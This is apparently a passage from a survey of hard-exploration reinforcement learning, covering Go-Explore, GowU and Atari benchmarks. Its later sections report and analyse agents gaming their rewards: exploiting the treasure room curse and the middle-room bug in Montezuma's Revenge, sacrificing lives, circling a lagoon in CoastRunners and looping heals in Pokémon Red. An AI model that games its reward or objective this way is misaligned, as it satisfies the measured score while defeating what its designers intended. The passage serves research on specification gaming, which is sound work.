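Another version uses knowledge of the game. In Pitfall, it defines a cell by the character's position on a coarse grid and the room number. In Montezuma's Revenge, it adds the level and the rooms where the character found the keys it is holding. Simple hand-written code extracts this information from the screen.

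The archive starts with a single cell, the beginning of the game. Go-Explore then repeats four steps.

It first chooses a cell at random, favouring cells it has seen less often. In the 2021 version without game knowledge, the weight of a cell is

W = 1/√(C + 1),

where C is the number of rounds of exploration that have passed through the cell. A cell that has come up in 3 rounds has a weight of 0.5, and one that has come up in 99 rounds has a weight of 0.1. This closely resembles the bonus based on pseudo-counts, except that it determines where exploration starts and has no effect on the agent's reward. With game knowledge, the 2019 version also favours cells with unvisited neighbours and, in Montezuma's Revenge, cells on the highest level reached so far.

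Go-Explore then returns to the cell by loading the saved state into the emulator, much as a player loads a saved game. The agent doesn't have to play its way back to the cell, so it can't fail on the way.

From there it makes 100 random choices, which take just under seven seconds of play. Each time, it has a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous action, so it holds an action for about 20 choices on average. It stops early if the episode ends.

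Finally, Go-Explore updates the archive. For each new cell, it saves the emulator state, the full sequence of actions that led there, the score and the number of steps. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score than before, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry. Cells stay in the archive even if their scores are low, so Go-Explore cannot learn to stand still to avoid the small penalties in Pitfall.

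Saving progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to complete a long route. In the earlier illustration, passing ten obstacles in a row, each with probability 1/14, took about 290 billion attempts. If the agent can restart from the last obstacle it passed, but picks that cell only once in every hundred rounds, it needs about 1,400 rounds per obstacle, or 14,000 in total.

### Turning a lucky run into a reliable policy

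This kind of exploration produces a *trajectory*, a fixed sequence of actions with a high score. The sequence works only if the game behaves exactly as it did before, and one repeated action can ruin it. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase that trains a neural network to play well when the game is partly random. This phase uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn from a recording of a human player.

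The agent learns to fetch the first key in Montezuma's Revenge by starting right in front of it, where it only has to jump. Once it does this consistently, it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and so on back to the beginning. At each new starting point, it has already learned to play most of what follows. The algorithm moves the starting point back when at least 20 per cent of attempts score as much as the recording did over the same stretch.

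The agent trains on the game's points and does not have to copy the recording, so it can do better than the recording. Salimans and Chen recorded a single game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent scored 74,500 by picking up more diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which was too much computing to repeat the run and check how reliable the method was.

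Ecoffet and colleagues found the backward algorithm unreliable with a single demonstration. When they used trajectories that finished level one, only 40 per cent of their attempts succeeded. But Go-Explore can produce as many demonstrations as needed, and when they trained each agent on ten trajectories from separate runs, all five attempts succeeded.

The rarity of a behaviour is less reassuring when an agent can be trained with the backward algorithm. An ordinary policy gradient agent that succeeds once in 500,000 attempts trains on that success briefly and may forget how to repeat it. The backward algorithm takes the starting points for all later training from that one success, so a behaviour the agent has found only once can become one it repeats in almost every game.

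### What Go-Explore scored

Go-Explore has two kinds of score. An exploration score is the score of the best trajectory a run found in a game without randomness. A trained score is a neural network's average over many games with sticky actions and random no-op starts. Only the trained scores are comparable with other agents' scores.

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase on Montezuma's Revenge 100 times without game knowledge, for 1.2 billion frames each. The runs found 35 rooms on average, and 57 of them finished level one. The average exploration score was 57,439, but this is inflated because most of the successful runs exploited a bug in the game. After the team removed the trajectories that used the bug, the trained agents averaged 43,763 and finished level one in 99.8 per cent of games.

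With game knowledge, exploration reached an average of 238 rooms, nine levels and 148,220 points. Ecoffet and colleagues then trained agents on trajectories that stopped at the end of level three and scored at most 51,900 points. The later levels are almost the same as the third, so the trained agents kept going, finishing about 50 levels and scoring 666,474 points on average.

Pitfall was harder. Without game knowledge, Go-Explore found about 22 rooms and no treasure. It discovered almost nothing new after 500 million frames, probably because the shrunken screens put too many different places in the same cell. With 16 shades of grey instead of eight, it found up to 30 rooms and then ran out of memory. With game knowledge, it visited all 255 rooms and found trajectories worth 70,264 points on average.

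The backward algorithm could not learn these full-length trajectories, perhaps because rooms that look alike require different actions. It did learn trajectories cut to half the length of a game. The resulting agents averaged 59,494 points, although the best trajectory they had trained on scored 45,643.

The 2021 version of Go-Explore adjusts its cells as it explores. It tries different picture sizes and numbers of shades on a sample of recent screens, and looks for the highest value of

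O = H/√(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells that the sample falls into and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, and is 1 when every cell has the same number. Twice as many cells as the target, filled evenly, would give a value of about 0.71. The formula therefore penalises cells that are too broad as well as cells that are too narrow. With this change, Go-Explore found treasure in Pitfall without game knowledge, and its exploration scores averaged 6,945 there and 24,758 on Montezuma's Revenge.

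These are the trained scores for both versions:

| Version | Game knowledge in the cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No | 43,763 | No treasure to train on |
| 2019 | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The highest score on Montezuma's Revenge is above the human world record of about 1.2 million, and the highest on Pitfall is close to the 112,000 points available from treasures. Both scores depended heavily on game knowledge. Without it, the 2021 agents scored about a fortieth as much on Montezuma's Revenge and a fifteenth as much on Pitfall.

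Ecoffet and colleagues also trained agents without game knowledge on nine other games that were hard to explore or on which earlier agents had scored below the average human. The agents beat the average human on all nine, including Skiing. Starting near the end of a good run also makes it easier to tell which action caused a penalty, because only a few actions could have caused it.

### Random actions from a better place

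Go-Explore's exploration phase uses no neural network. It chooses actions at random and never learns to climb a ladder or avoid a skull. If the same kind of random play leaves DQN in the first room but takes Go-Explore through a whole level, most of the difference must come from where the random play starts.

Repeating actions surely helps too, as it did in the experiments by Dabney and colleagues. But their agent always began at the start of the game, and repeating actions made a modest difference to it, far smaller than the difference between zero and 24,758 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The rule for choosing cells is also unlikely to explain most of the gain. Under the 2019 rule without game knowledge, a new cell was only about four times as likely to be chosen as a heavily used one.

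Go-Explore's exploration is still directed, because it uses a record of visited states to choose where to start, but each burst of play is as undirected as an untrained agent's. Random play cannot reach a treasure ten obstacles from the start of the game, but the same treasure is only one obstacle away from a state saved just before the last obstacle. Evidence that random exploration misses a behaviour therefore applies only to the states where the agent begins its episodes. A developer who starts training episodes partway through a task, perhaps just to save time, can bring distant behaviour within reach without changing how the agent explores.

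Agents can also score well on these games without saved states. Agent57, from 2020, starts every game at the beginning and relies on novelty bonuses. Ecoffet and colleagues compared it with the 2021 version of Go-Explore that uses no game knowledge, and Go-Explore scored higher on seven of eleven games. Agent57 scored higher on Gravitar, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture, but it played without sticky actions and trained for 100 billion frames, while Go-Explore used 30 billion on most games.

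### A test of the diagnosis

The Atari results show that returning to saved states works, but they do not establish that derailment held back other agents. The task in which a robot arm has to put an object on a shelf tests this more directly, because the novelty-bonus agent that failed at it used the same cells as Go-Explore. These cells recorded roughly where the gripper was, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the right shelf and, for the two shelves with doors, how far the door and its latch had moved. The bonus for entering a cell was 1/√n, where n was the number of episodes in which the agent had entered it.

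Go-Explore reached every shelf within 20 million frames, while the agent with the bonus had entered only a fraction of the cells after a billion frames. Both methods used the same description of the task, so a poor measure of novelty cannot explain the difference.

Ecoffet and colleagues then examined 20 runs of the bonus agent. In all of them, the arm discovered how to touch the object and how to grasp it by closing both sides of the gripper around it. In 18 runs, though, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. Of the other two runs, one never lifted the object and the other lifted it less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. The agent mostly failed to repeat the grasp, even though grasping often earned one of the largest bonuses available.

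Derailment could explain this result, but so could slow learning. The agent might fail to repeat a grasp because its random movements spoil it, or because PPO learns too little from a few successes. An experiment could separate the two by varying the amount of randomness while keeping everything else the same. The agent found the grasp in every run, so it did not fail for lack of a first success.

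The arm could also learn the task. When Ecoffet and colleagues applied the backward algorithm to Go-Explore's trajectories, 198 of 200 training runs produced a policy that succeeded reliably. These agents also used PPO, but they started their training next to the reward.

There is less direct evidence for detachment. The two mazes are a thought experiment, and none of these results measures how often an agent abandons a promising place. Burda and colleagues suspected that an early choice between left and right determined much of an agent's final score in the RND runs on Montezuma's Revenge, which would be consistent with detachment.

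### The objection to restoring states

Go-Explore's first announcement started a debate about whether its results could be fairly compared with those of other agents. Go-Explore could reload any moment of a game that always behaved the same way, while other agents had to play from the beginning every time and many faced randomness throughout training.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that some tasks require an agent to learn in the real world, where nobody can restore a saved state. For many others, developers train in a simulator and need only the finished agent to cope with randomness. Robots are the main example, because training them directly is slow and can damage them. Ecoffet and colleagues see no reason to avoid restoring states in the simulator if it helps to find a solution.

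Restoring states has two separate advantages. It saves time, and it keeps lucky outcomes.

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, note that Go-Explore could instead replay the saved actions from the start of the game. They estimate that loading the state finishes level one 45 times faster. The 2019 paper gives more detail on how many frames each approach would need:

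| Goal | Restoring states | Replaying actions |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, level one, no game knowledge | 640 million | 33 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, level one, game knowledge | 58 million | 1.5 billion |
| Pitfall, 47,534 points, game knowledge | 794 million | 101 billion |

Agents without novelty bonuses had failed to finish level one in up to 22 billion frames. If Go-Explore had returned to states by replaying its actions instead of restoring saved states, it would still have beaten these agents easily with game knowledge. Without game knowledge, it would have needed an average of 33 billion frames, more than any of them had used, even counting only the 57 per cent of runs that succeeded. On equal terms, the case for Go-Explore without game knowledge is weaker than its scores suggest.

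The second advantage is harder to remove, because replaying actions also depends on the game behaving the same way each time. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway but could use a distant bridge. Suppose the highway has ten lanes and the robot has a one-half chance of surviving each. It needs about 20 attempts to get across if it saves its progress after every lane, but without saving it succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. The archive will then keep the short route across the road rather than the longer one over the bridge, although no policy could follow the short route safely. Exploration scores would then overstate what an agent can learn to do. Ecoffet and colleagues report that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

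Policy-based Go-Explore, from the 2021 paper, addresses both points. It never restores a state, and it trains with sticky actions from the start. It still keeps an archive and chooses cells from it, but a neural network has to return to the chosen cell by playing the game.

Distant goals are hard for such a network, so Go-Explore gives it the route one cell at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell and 3 for reaching the last one. It may skip up to nine cells if it finds a shortcut. It also trains on the successful trajectories in the archive, which helps it learn to get past obstacles it has rarely passed. To limit derailment, its actions gradually become more random only when it takes longer to reach the next cell than the original trajectory did.

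Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. In both games, it used game knowledge to define the cells. The best comparison may be the position-counting agent by Choi and colleagues, which reached 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge, but it had only two billion frames and had to learn positions for itself.

These scores show that an agent can return to distant places and explore from them without restoring states. They are far below the 1,731,645 and 102,571 that the state-restoring version reached with similar game knowledge, although they were still rising when training stopped. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test the policy-based version without game knowledge, so it remains unclear how well an agent would do without either game knowledge or restored states.

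After each return, the agent explored either by taking random actions or by using its network to head for other cells, with equal probability. At first both methods found new cells at about the same rate, but by the end the network had found roughly four times as many as random actions had. Once the network had learned to cross an obstacle, it could do so again, whereas random actions had to cross it by chance every time.

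### Choosing where to start

Go-Explore depends on a good definition of cells, as its first results on Pitfall showed. GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), a Google Research algorithm from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), does not use cells. It runs many copies of the game, called particles, in parallel and repeatedly copies the most promising ones.

Each particle picks a random action and holds it for between 3 and 20 steps, with a one-in-five chance at each step of drawing a random action instead. A particle that loses a life counts as dead. A particle that earns points stops immediately, so it cannot die before GowU has saved its progress.

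GowU then picks the living particle with the highest score as the winner, breaking ties by novelty, which it measures with RND's prediction error. Because points are rare in these games, novelty often determines the winner. GowU replaces the dead particles with copies of the winner, while the other survivors continue from where they are. After several rounds, it moves the whole group to the winner's position.

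If every particle in a group dies, GowU returns each one to an earlier saved state, up to 20 saves back. This *rollback* lets the group escape situations that were already hopeless, such as the middle of a fall. In the Atari experiments, GowU ran four groups at once, and any group with a lower score than the overall leader restarted from the leader's position.

Mhammedi and Cohan ran GowU 100 times on each of three games, with up to 600 million frames per run, then trained agents on the best trajectories with the backward algorithm. Both phases used sticky actions.

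| Game | GowU, exploration | GowU, trained | Go-Explore without game knowledge, trained | PPO with RND bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,954 | −3 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 |

On Pitfall, GowU's trained agents did about as well as those from Go-Explore with game knowledge. Their worst training run averaged 97,090 points, so the result does not depend on a few lucky runs.

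GowU and RND measure novelty in the same way. RND used it as a reward for a PPO agent and found no treasure in Pitfall, while GowU used it to choose where random play should start and found most of the treasures. Mhammedi and Cohan also ran GowU on Montezuma's Revenge without the novelty measure, and exploration failed. At least in GowU, then, restoring states and acting at random is not enough without some way to tell which states are worth returning to.

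But GowU had more help than the PPO agent. It could restore states and detect when the player lost a life. Sticky actions during exploration do not remove the highway problem, because GowU saves a particle's progress whether it came from good actions or luck. In Pitfall, any loss of points also counted as death, and Mhammedi and Cohan switched off the twenty-minute timer while GowU explored. They switched it back on for training and testing, so the trained agents' scores come from games of normal length. In Montezuma's Revenge, they added a rule to stop GowU from exploiting a bug.

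In Pitfall, GowU treats every penalty as death and discards any particle that loses even one point. This makes it efficient, but it would miss a high-scoring route that begins with a small loss. Go-Explore would keep the cells along such a route.

GowU also worked outside Atari. In one simulated task, a robot hand with 24 joints has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. Mhammedi and Cohan made the search easier by adding a reward for first touching the hammer. Random movements then found a solution after about 27,000 frames on average, and the trained agents succeeded almost every time. In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze with no reward before the goal. GowU found a way through after about 10 million frames, and the trained agents succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts.

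Another way to choose starting points is by the shape of the explored area. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to Go-Explore's formula for choosing cells. This term favours cells on the edge of an unvisited region that the archive surrounds, such as a closed room the agent has walked all the way around. If repeated attempts from those cells fail, the algorithm gives up on the region.

TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, and Go-Explore found it in 152. On Montezuma's Revenge, TopoExplore entered a surrounded room sooner than Go-Explore in five of six paired runs, but the score stayed the same because the game has few such rooms. A better rule for choosing cells can therefore speed up exploration, but how much it helps depends on the layout of the world.

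## Unintended exploits found once agents could reach them

Go-Explore and GowU explored parts of Montezuma's Revenge that earlier agents had rarely or never reached. Some of the points they collected there came from bugs in the game.

### The treasure room curse

The game normally moves a player out of the treasure room after a short time, but a particular sequence of actions prevents this. Gems worth 1,000 points each then keep appearing for the player to collect, but the player can never leave. The bug was little known but already documented. Ecoffet and colleagues take its name, the "treasure room curse", from an online list of hidden features in Atari games.

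In the 2019 runs without game knowledge, Go-Explore discovered the curse, a bug that let the agent stay in the treasure room. Of 100 runs, 57 finished level one, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring trajectory used the bug. These runs had also found a way out of the room, but staying earned more points.

Using the exploit could yield more points than finishing the game. The trajectories that Ecoffet and colleagues later used to train their best agents had scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points on finishing level three, which amounts to solving the game. The 100 runs without game knowledge averaged 57,439 points, although 43 of them never finished level one and only one finished level two.

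Go-Explore's archive probably steered exploration toward the bug. When Go-Explore replaces a cell's entry with a higher-scoring one, it also resets some of the counts that determine how often it explores from that cell. Every extra gem raises the score, which could repeatedly reset these counts for cells in the treasure room and make Go-Explore more likely to return to them.

Runs with game knowledge exploited the bug less because they tracked the level and explored more often from the highest one reached. In the formula that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, a cell's weight falls by a factor of ten for each level it lies below the highest. Once a run has reached level three, a cell in the first treasure room is a hundred times less likely to be chosen than a similar cell on level three. An agent that has triggered the bug can't reach a new level, so exploration continues mostly from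 trajectories that avoided it. In 2019, the highest scores in these runs came from trajectories that had finished many levels, and none of them had triggered the bug.

For the runs without game knowledge, the team filtered out the bug before training agents by discarding every trajectory that ended on a lower level than the highest in its archive. A trajectory that has reached a new level must have left the previous treasure room, so it can't have triggered the curse there. The filter would miss a curse triggered on the highest level itself, but few runs can have got that far.

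This filter is simple, but it uses the level number, which was unavailable during the exploration phase. It also works only because the team already knew about the bug and that it traps the player.

### The middle-room bug

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan reported another endless source of points. Each level has a middle room with a torch, a rope on the right and a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If the agent jumps left from the rope and hits the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as it does when the agent opens a door.

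This matters because the agent can repeat it forever without leaving the level. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it, return to the rope and jump again.

GowU is very vulnerable to a loop like this because it copies the particle with the highest score. A particle that repeats the loop gains points each time, so all 128 particles could end up as copies of it.

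Researchers had been testing agents on this game since 2013, yet Mhammedi and Cohan describe the bug as previously undocumented. An earlier agent may have triggered it unnoticed. The best RND run in 2018 visited all 24 rooms of level one, so it must have passed through the middle room. An agent that hit the platform by accident would have lost a key and gained some points, but its final score would not have shown where those points came from.

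### A detector for one bug

To keep GowU from entering the loop, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that runs whenever a particle earns points during exploration. It compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the same patch from the middle rooms of several levels. A close match means that the agent is in the middle room. The check then measures how much the area around the rope changed over the last four frames. A large change suggests that the agent has just jumped. If both tests are positive, GowU treats the particle as dead and discards it.

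The detector for Montezuma's Revenge contains pictures of a particular room, the position of a particular rope and a human judgement that points earned in that room should not count. Mhammedi and Cohan state in their abstract that their Atari results do not rely on domain-specific knowledge, which is hard to accept as it stands for this game.

The detector does not help GowU find keys or treasure, whereas Go-Explore's hand-written cells help much more with exploration. GowU can find rewards without game knowledge, but it needed some to reject a reward that its designers did not want. A general measure of novelty or score could not have distinguished that reward, because the unwanted points look the same as any others.

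Mhammedi and Cohan have a separate rule for the treasure room curse. When they test a trained agent, they discard any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. This rule, too, works only against an exploit that somebody has already described.

The detector keeps the middle-room loop out of the trajectories that training starts from, but neither check changes the rewards in the training phase, so an agent that found either bug during training would still have earned points for it.

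### The key that reappears

The middle-room loop depends on the first room's key coming back, and published accounts disagree about whether that is a fault.

Salimans and Chen came across the reappearing key in 2018, when they trained an agent on a recorded human game. Nearly nine minutes into one of its games, the agent used a key that had reappeared and then took a different route from the recording. OpenAI's notes on the code describe this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", but in their December 2018 paper Salimans and Chen call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". Mhammedi and Cohan also call it a feature, not a bug, noting that some levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it.

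Running the game on an original console would show whether the emulator is at fault, because the key would not reappear there if it were. Mhammedi and Cohan's argument already makes an emulator flaw unlikely, because players could not finish those levels without the reappearing key.

Some of GowU's best agents move back and forth between the first room and the next until the key returns, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. The designers may have wanted the key to reappear without wanting players to use it this way. The tactic sometimes lets the agents finish levels faster, and Mhammedi and Cohan attribute their highest scores to it. The best of GowU's ten training runs averaged 263,111 points, compared with 196,312 for all ten.

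The agents still finish the levels, but they skip much of the pyramid that the designers built. Whether this is clever play or an unintended exploit depends on what the designers wanted, which the score doesn't measure. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the jump onto the platform but allowed the waiting, and their published scores depend on that decision.

When Salimans and Chen announced their agent in July 2018, they presented its freedom to depart from the human player's recording as an advantage. They wrote that an agent that maximises the score can find solutions the player may not have considered. Those solutions can include ones that nobody would have approved.

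### Faults in the emulator

Stronger agents also encountered faults in the software connecting them to the game. In a supplement to their 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues describe two that affected Montezuma's Revenge.

The game's score counter resets to zero when it passes one million, and the Arcade Learning Environment treated this as a loss of a million points. Before Go-Explore, no agent had come near such a score. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the fault. Otherwise, training would have penalized their agents for passing a million and might have taught them to stop just short of it.

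The counters in other games may have the same limit. In the 2021 exploration runs, Go-Explore's best trajectories averaged between 996,000 and one million points in each of eight games. On Frostbite, they averaged 999,990 points, compared with 10,003 for the best earlier agent and 4,335 for an average human. So many scores just below a million are unlikely to be a coincidence. The totals do not show whether Go-Explore reached them through good play, lucky outcomes it could save, or a bug.

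The other fault came to light because policy-based Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or to return more quickly to the entrance of a room. Losing a life costs no points. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues had called it a strict waste of time, because it sends the player back to a place they have already seen.

Because the agent sacrificed lives along the way, it often reached the treasure room on its last one. In the Arcade Learning Environment, unlike in the original game, a player on their last life can't advance to the next level. The team got around this fault by ending each episode at the first death, which also stopped the sacrifices.

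Policy-based Go-Explore found a trick of this kind without ever restoring a saved state, so an agent does not need that ability to find one. The people who had thought carefully about death in this game also failed to predict that dying would be useful.

Ecoffet and colleagues did predict a similar trick in Pitfall, and they deliberately let Go-Explore use it. A player who dies restarts on the left side of the room, so an agent that enters from the right can skip the hazards in between by dying.

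### Searching NetHack

Testers can also use the same kind of search to look for faults deliberately. Antithesis, a software testing company, sells a tool that explores the states a program can get into. The company has used NetHack as a test since its early days. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back out, and a single death ends the game.

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the tool finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds, the numbers that fix the game's random events. The median time for successful searches was under two minutes. Other AI systems had won only narrowly, with lucky seeds and easier characters. This is a company's account of its own product. The tool also relies on a person or an AI agent to describe part of the task, and the search fills in the rest.

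Winning is the intended goal of NetHack, so these results show how far such a search can reach, but not how many exploits it finds. A path that works on one seed may also depend on luck, like Go-Explore's route across the busy highway.

The closest thing to an exploit in this account came from a bot called SWAGGINZZZ, which won a very fast game of NetHack in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers and manipulating them with actions that took no game time. Developers soon fixed the weakness. The bot's programmers had built it to predict random numbers, so its win is not evidence of what an exploring agent would discover.

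One founder of Antithesis, a software-testing tool, wanted a general way to test software, and the other wanted a *fuzzer* (a program that tries huge numbers of generated inputs) clever enough to beat NetHack. They gradually realised they were describing the same thing. Ecoffet and colleagues made a similar point about the treasure room curse, suggesting that developers could use algorithms like Go-Explore to find bugs before releasing a game or simulator.

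### Why weaker agents missed the exploits

An agent that never uses an exploit may never have had the chance. The probability that a run finds an exploit is

P(finds it) = P(reaches the place) × P(finds it there).

For the treasure room curse and Go-Explore without game knowledge, the first factor is 57 per cent and the second is at least 89 per cent (51 out of 57). Their product is at least about 51 per cent.

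The early agents without novelty bonuses never finished level one, so their chance of reaching the treasure room was close to zero. They would almost never have used the curse even if they were certain to use it once there, so the fact that they never did is no evidence that they would have left the room. RND agents finished level one in about one run in ten, which is too few runs to say much about them either.

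Go-Explore's method supports this explanation. No training had steered its random actions towards the bug. It found the bug because it could restart many times from states in or near the treasure room.

Even an agent that reaches the right room may be unlikely to find an exploit there. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues used game knowledge to train agents that finished about 50 levels per game, and so left about 50 treasure rooms without triggering the curse. The agents had trained on trajectories that did not use the bug, and the sequence of actions needed to trigger it may have been very unlikely under their policy.

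The agents may also have had little to gain from the curse. They averaged 666,474 points in at most 400,000 frames, or at least 100 points per second. Using the curse would have scored faster only if a new gem had appeared at least every ten seconds.

Earlier agents had already reached the room where the middle-room bug occurs. But the bug also requires a key and a particular jump from the rope, and an agent may visit the room many times without combining them. Nobody noticed the bug in the 2019 runs of Go-Explore with game knowledge, even though it found more than 200 rooms per run. Either it never made the jump with a key, or it did and nobody noticed.

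### Exploits that nobody has found

The published record contains only exploits that an agent found and a person recognised. The number of others is unknown, and more searches would only partly determine it.

GowU made 100 exploration runs on each game. By the earlier formula for repeated failures, an exploit would need at least a 3 per cent chance of occurring in each run to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of them, and someone would still have to notice it.

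The treasure room curse and the middle-room bug are easy to notice because they trap the agent on one level, and the agents that waited for the key stood out for having the highest scores. A bug that gave a few hundred points once per game without delaying the agent could easily go unnoticed.

A large exploit can also hide smaller ones. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that finished level one, the best trajectory ended in the treasure room, so looking only at that trajectory would have revealed little about bugs elsewhere. Blocking an exploit changes what the search finds next. Once the detector blocked the middle-room loop, GowU could go on to later parts of the game, which may have other faults.

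Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have not seen, and software testers can apply it to bugs. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ bugs, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

If one search finds ten bugs and another finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 20. The searches have found 14 different bugs between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

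This does not work for Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore found the treasure room curse, and GowU found the middle-room bug. Mhammedi and Cohan already knew about the curse when they wrote their rule against it, so the rule does not show that GowU found it independently. With no confirmed overlap, m is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. More searches might produce some overlap, but the estimate would probably be too low, because similar algorithms tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

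Researchers could also search for unwanted behaviour directly. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running Go-Explore in a robot simulator to find many different catastrophes, rather than only reward, and then training more careful agents on them. But someone would have to specify in advance what counts as a catastrophe. That is feasible for a robot falling over, but much harder for a fault like the middle-room bug, which nobody had described before GowU encountered it.

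## Unintended exploits that undirected exploration does find

Agents without novelty bonuses or saved states rarely had the chance to use the treasure room curse, because the treasure room is far from the start of the game. Other exploits are much closer to ordinary play, and agents that explore at random find them regularly.

### Eight Atari games with a score exploit

Bellemare and colleagues classified the Atari games in 2016 and put eight of the easy ones in a separate group: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down. A game belongs in this group if an ε-greedy agent maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They give Kung-Fu Master as an example and Boxing as a game where this does not happen.

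They do not describe the exploits, but other researchers have described some. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey. Punching the monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). *JAXtari* (2026), a fast new version of the Atari test games, has an option to deduct points for punching monkeys.

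In Kung-Fu Master, the player is supposed to fight through a castle and rescue his girlfriend. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) describes a small program that relies on a crouching punch, which is enough to wipe out the enemies and avoids half of the bullets. The program came from simulated evolution, so it only suggests what an ε-greedy agent might do. In Centipede, the same method produced a program that used no input from the screen. It earned a high score just by holding the joystick down and to the left and firing constantly from the corner. An agent that picks among 18 actions at random is very likely to find a strategy that repeats one of them.

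*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that Road Runner agents typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that looks very different from human play. The best human game recorded for that work scored 20,200 points. In the tests by Bellemare and colleagues, DQN averaged 31,614 and A3C 36,934, presumably through the same exploit.

But undirected agents do not find every exploit in this group. On Kangaroo, A3C averaged 47 points after 200 million frames with sticky actions, while DQN averaged 4,170. With a novelty bonus, A3C reached 5,476. Plain A3C failed to learn whatever the other two agents did to score, even though the game counts as easy to explore.

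Undirected exploration can also find exploits easily in hard-exploration games, even when it misses the best way to play. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes an agent in Alien, one of these games, that learned to pick up an item that makes the player invincible, go to the place where enemies appear, and collect points for each new one. Its training method, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the changes that score well. This method is undirected, like parameter noise.

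### The boat in CoastRunners

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing web game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent trained with this score as its reward. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

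The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by finishing the course normally.

The post does not name the training algorithm, so it isn't clean evidence about undirected exploration. It does show that an exploit can be close to normal play. A boat that races normally already hits targets. Turning back for a second target scores a little more, and better timing adds a little more, so the agent can learn to circle gradually.

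Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, point out that the layout of the course contributed to the problem along with the reward. Points for items along a path seem like a sensible way to get an agent to follow it, but if the items come back, the agent can earn more by staying where it is. They doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. A designer who checks only the reward function would miss the effect of the layout.

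### A healing loop in Pokémon Red

A more recent exploit was measured better. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with PPO on the early part of a 1996 Game Boy game. The player walks from town to town with a team of creatures called Pokémon, which fight wild Pokémon and those of other trainers.

The game gives so little feedback that the team wrote its own rewards. The agent earned 2 points for each event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, 0.005 for each new place it visited in an episode, and some points for leveling up its Pokémon. It also earned points for healing, up to 2.5 for bringing one Pokémon from no health to full health. A full recovery was worth more than an event and as much as 500 new places.

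Agents that started with a Pokémon called Bulbasaur learned to exploit the reward for healing. They fought wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that takes health from the other, so the battles went on almost endlessly and Bulbasaur kept recovering. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre and collected another reward. These agents healed 399 times per episode, compared with 13 times for the standard agent, which started with a different Pokémon, and 23 times for skilled human players. None of the Bulbasaur agents reached Cerulean City, the next town on the route. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, Bulbasaur agents got there in 26 per cent of episodes.

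In three other set-ups, at least one run in five learned a simpler version near the start of the game. The agent fought wild Pokémon near its home town and went back to the player's mother, who heals the player's Pokémon for free.

But exploration in these experiments wasn't entirely undirected, because the agents earned points for reaching new places, which is a simple novelty bonus. Without that bonus, the standard agent visited an average of 35 places, completed none of the milestones and never healed. Random actions alone apparently weren't enough to reach even the exploit near the home town. With the bonus, agents reached places where they could fight and heal, and the healing reward then kept some of them there.

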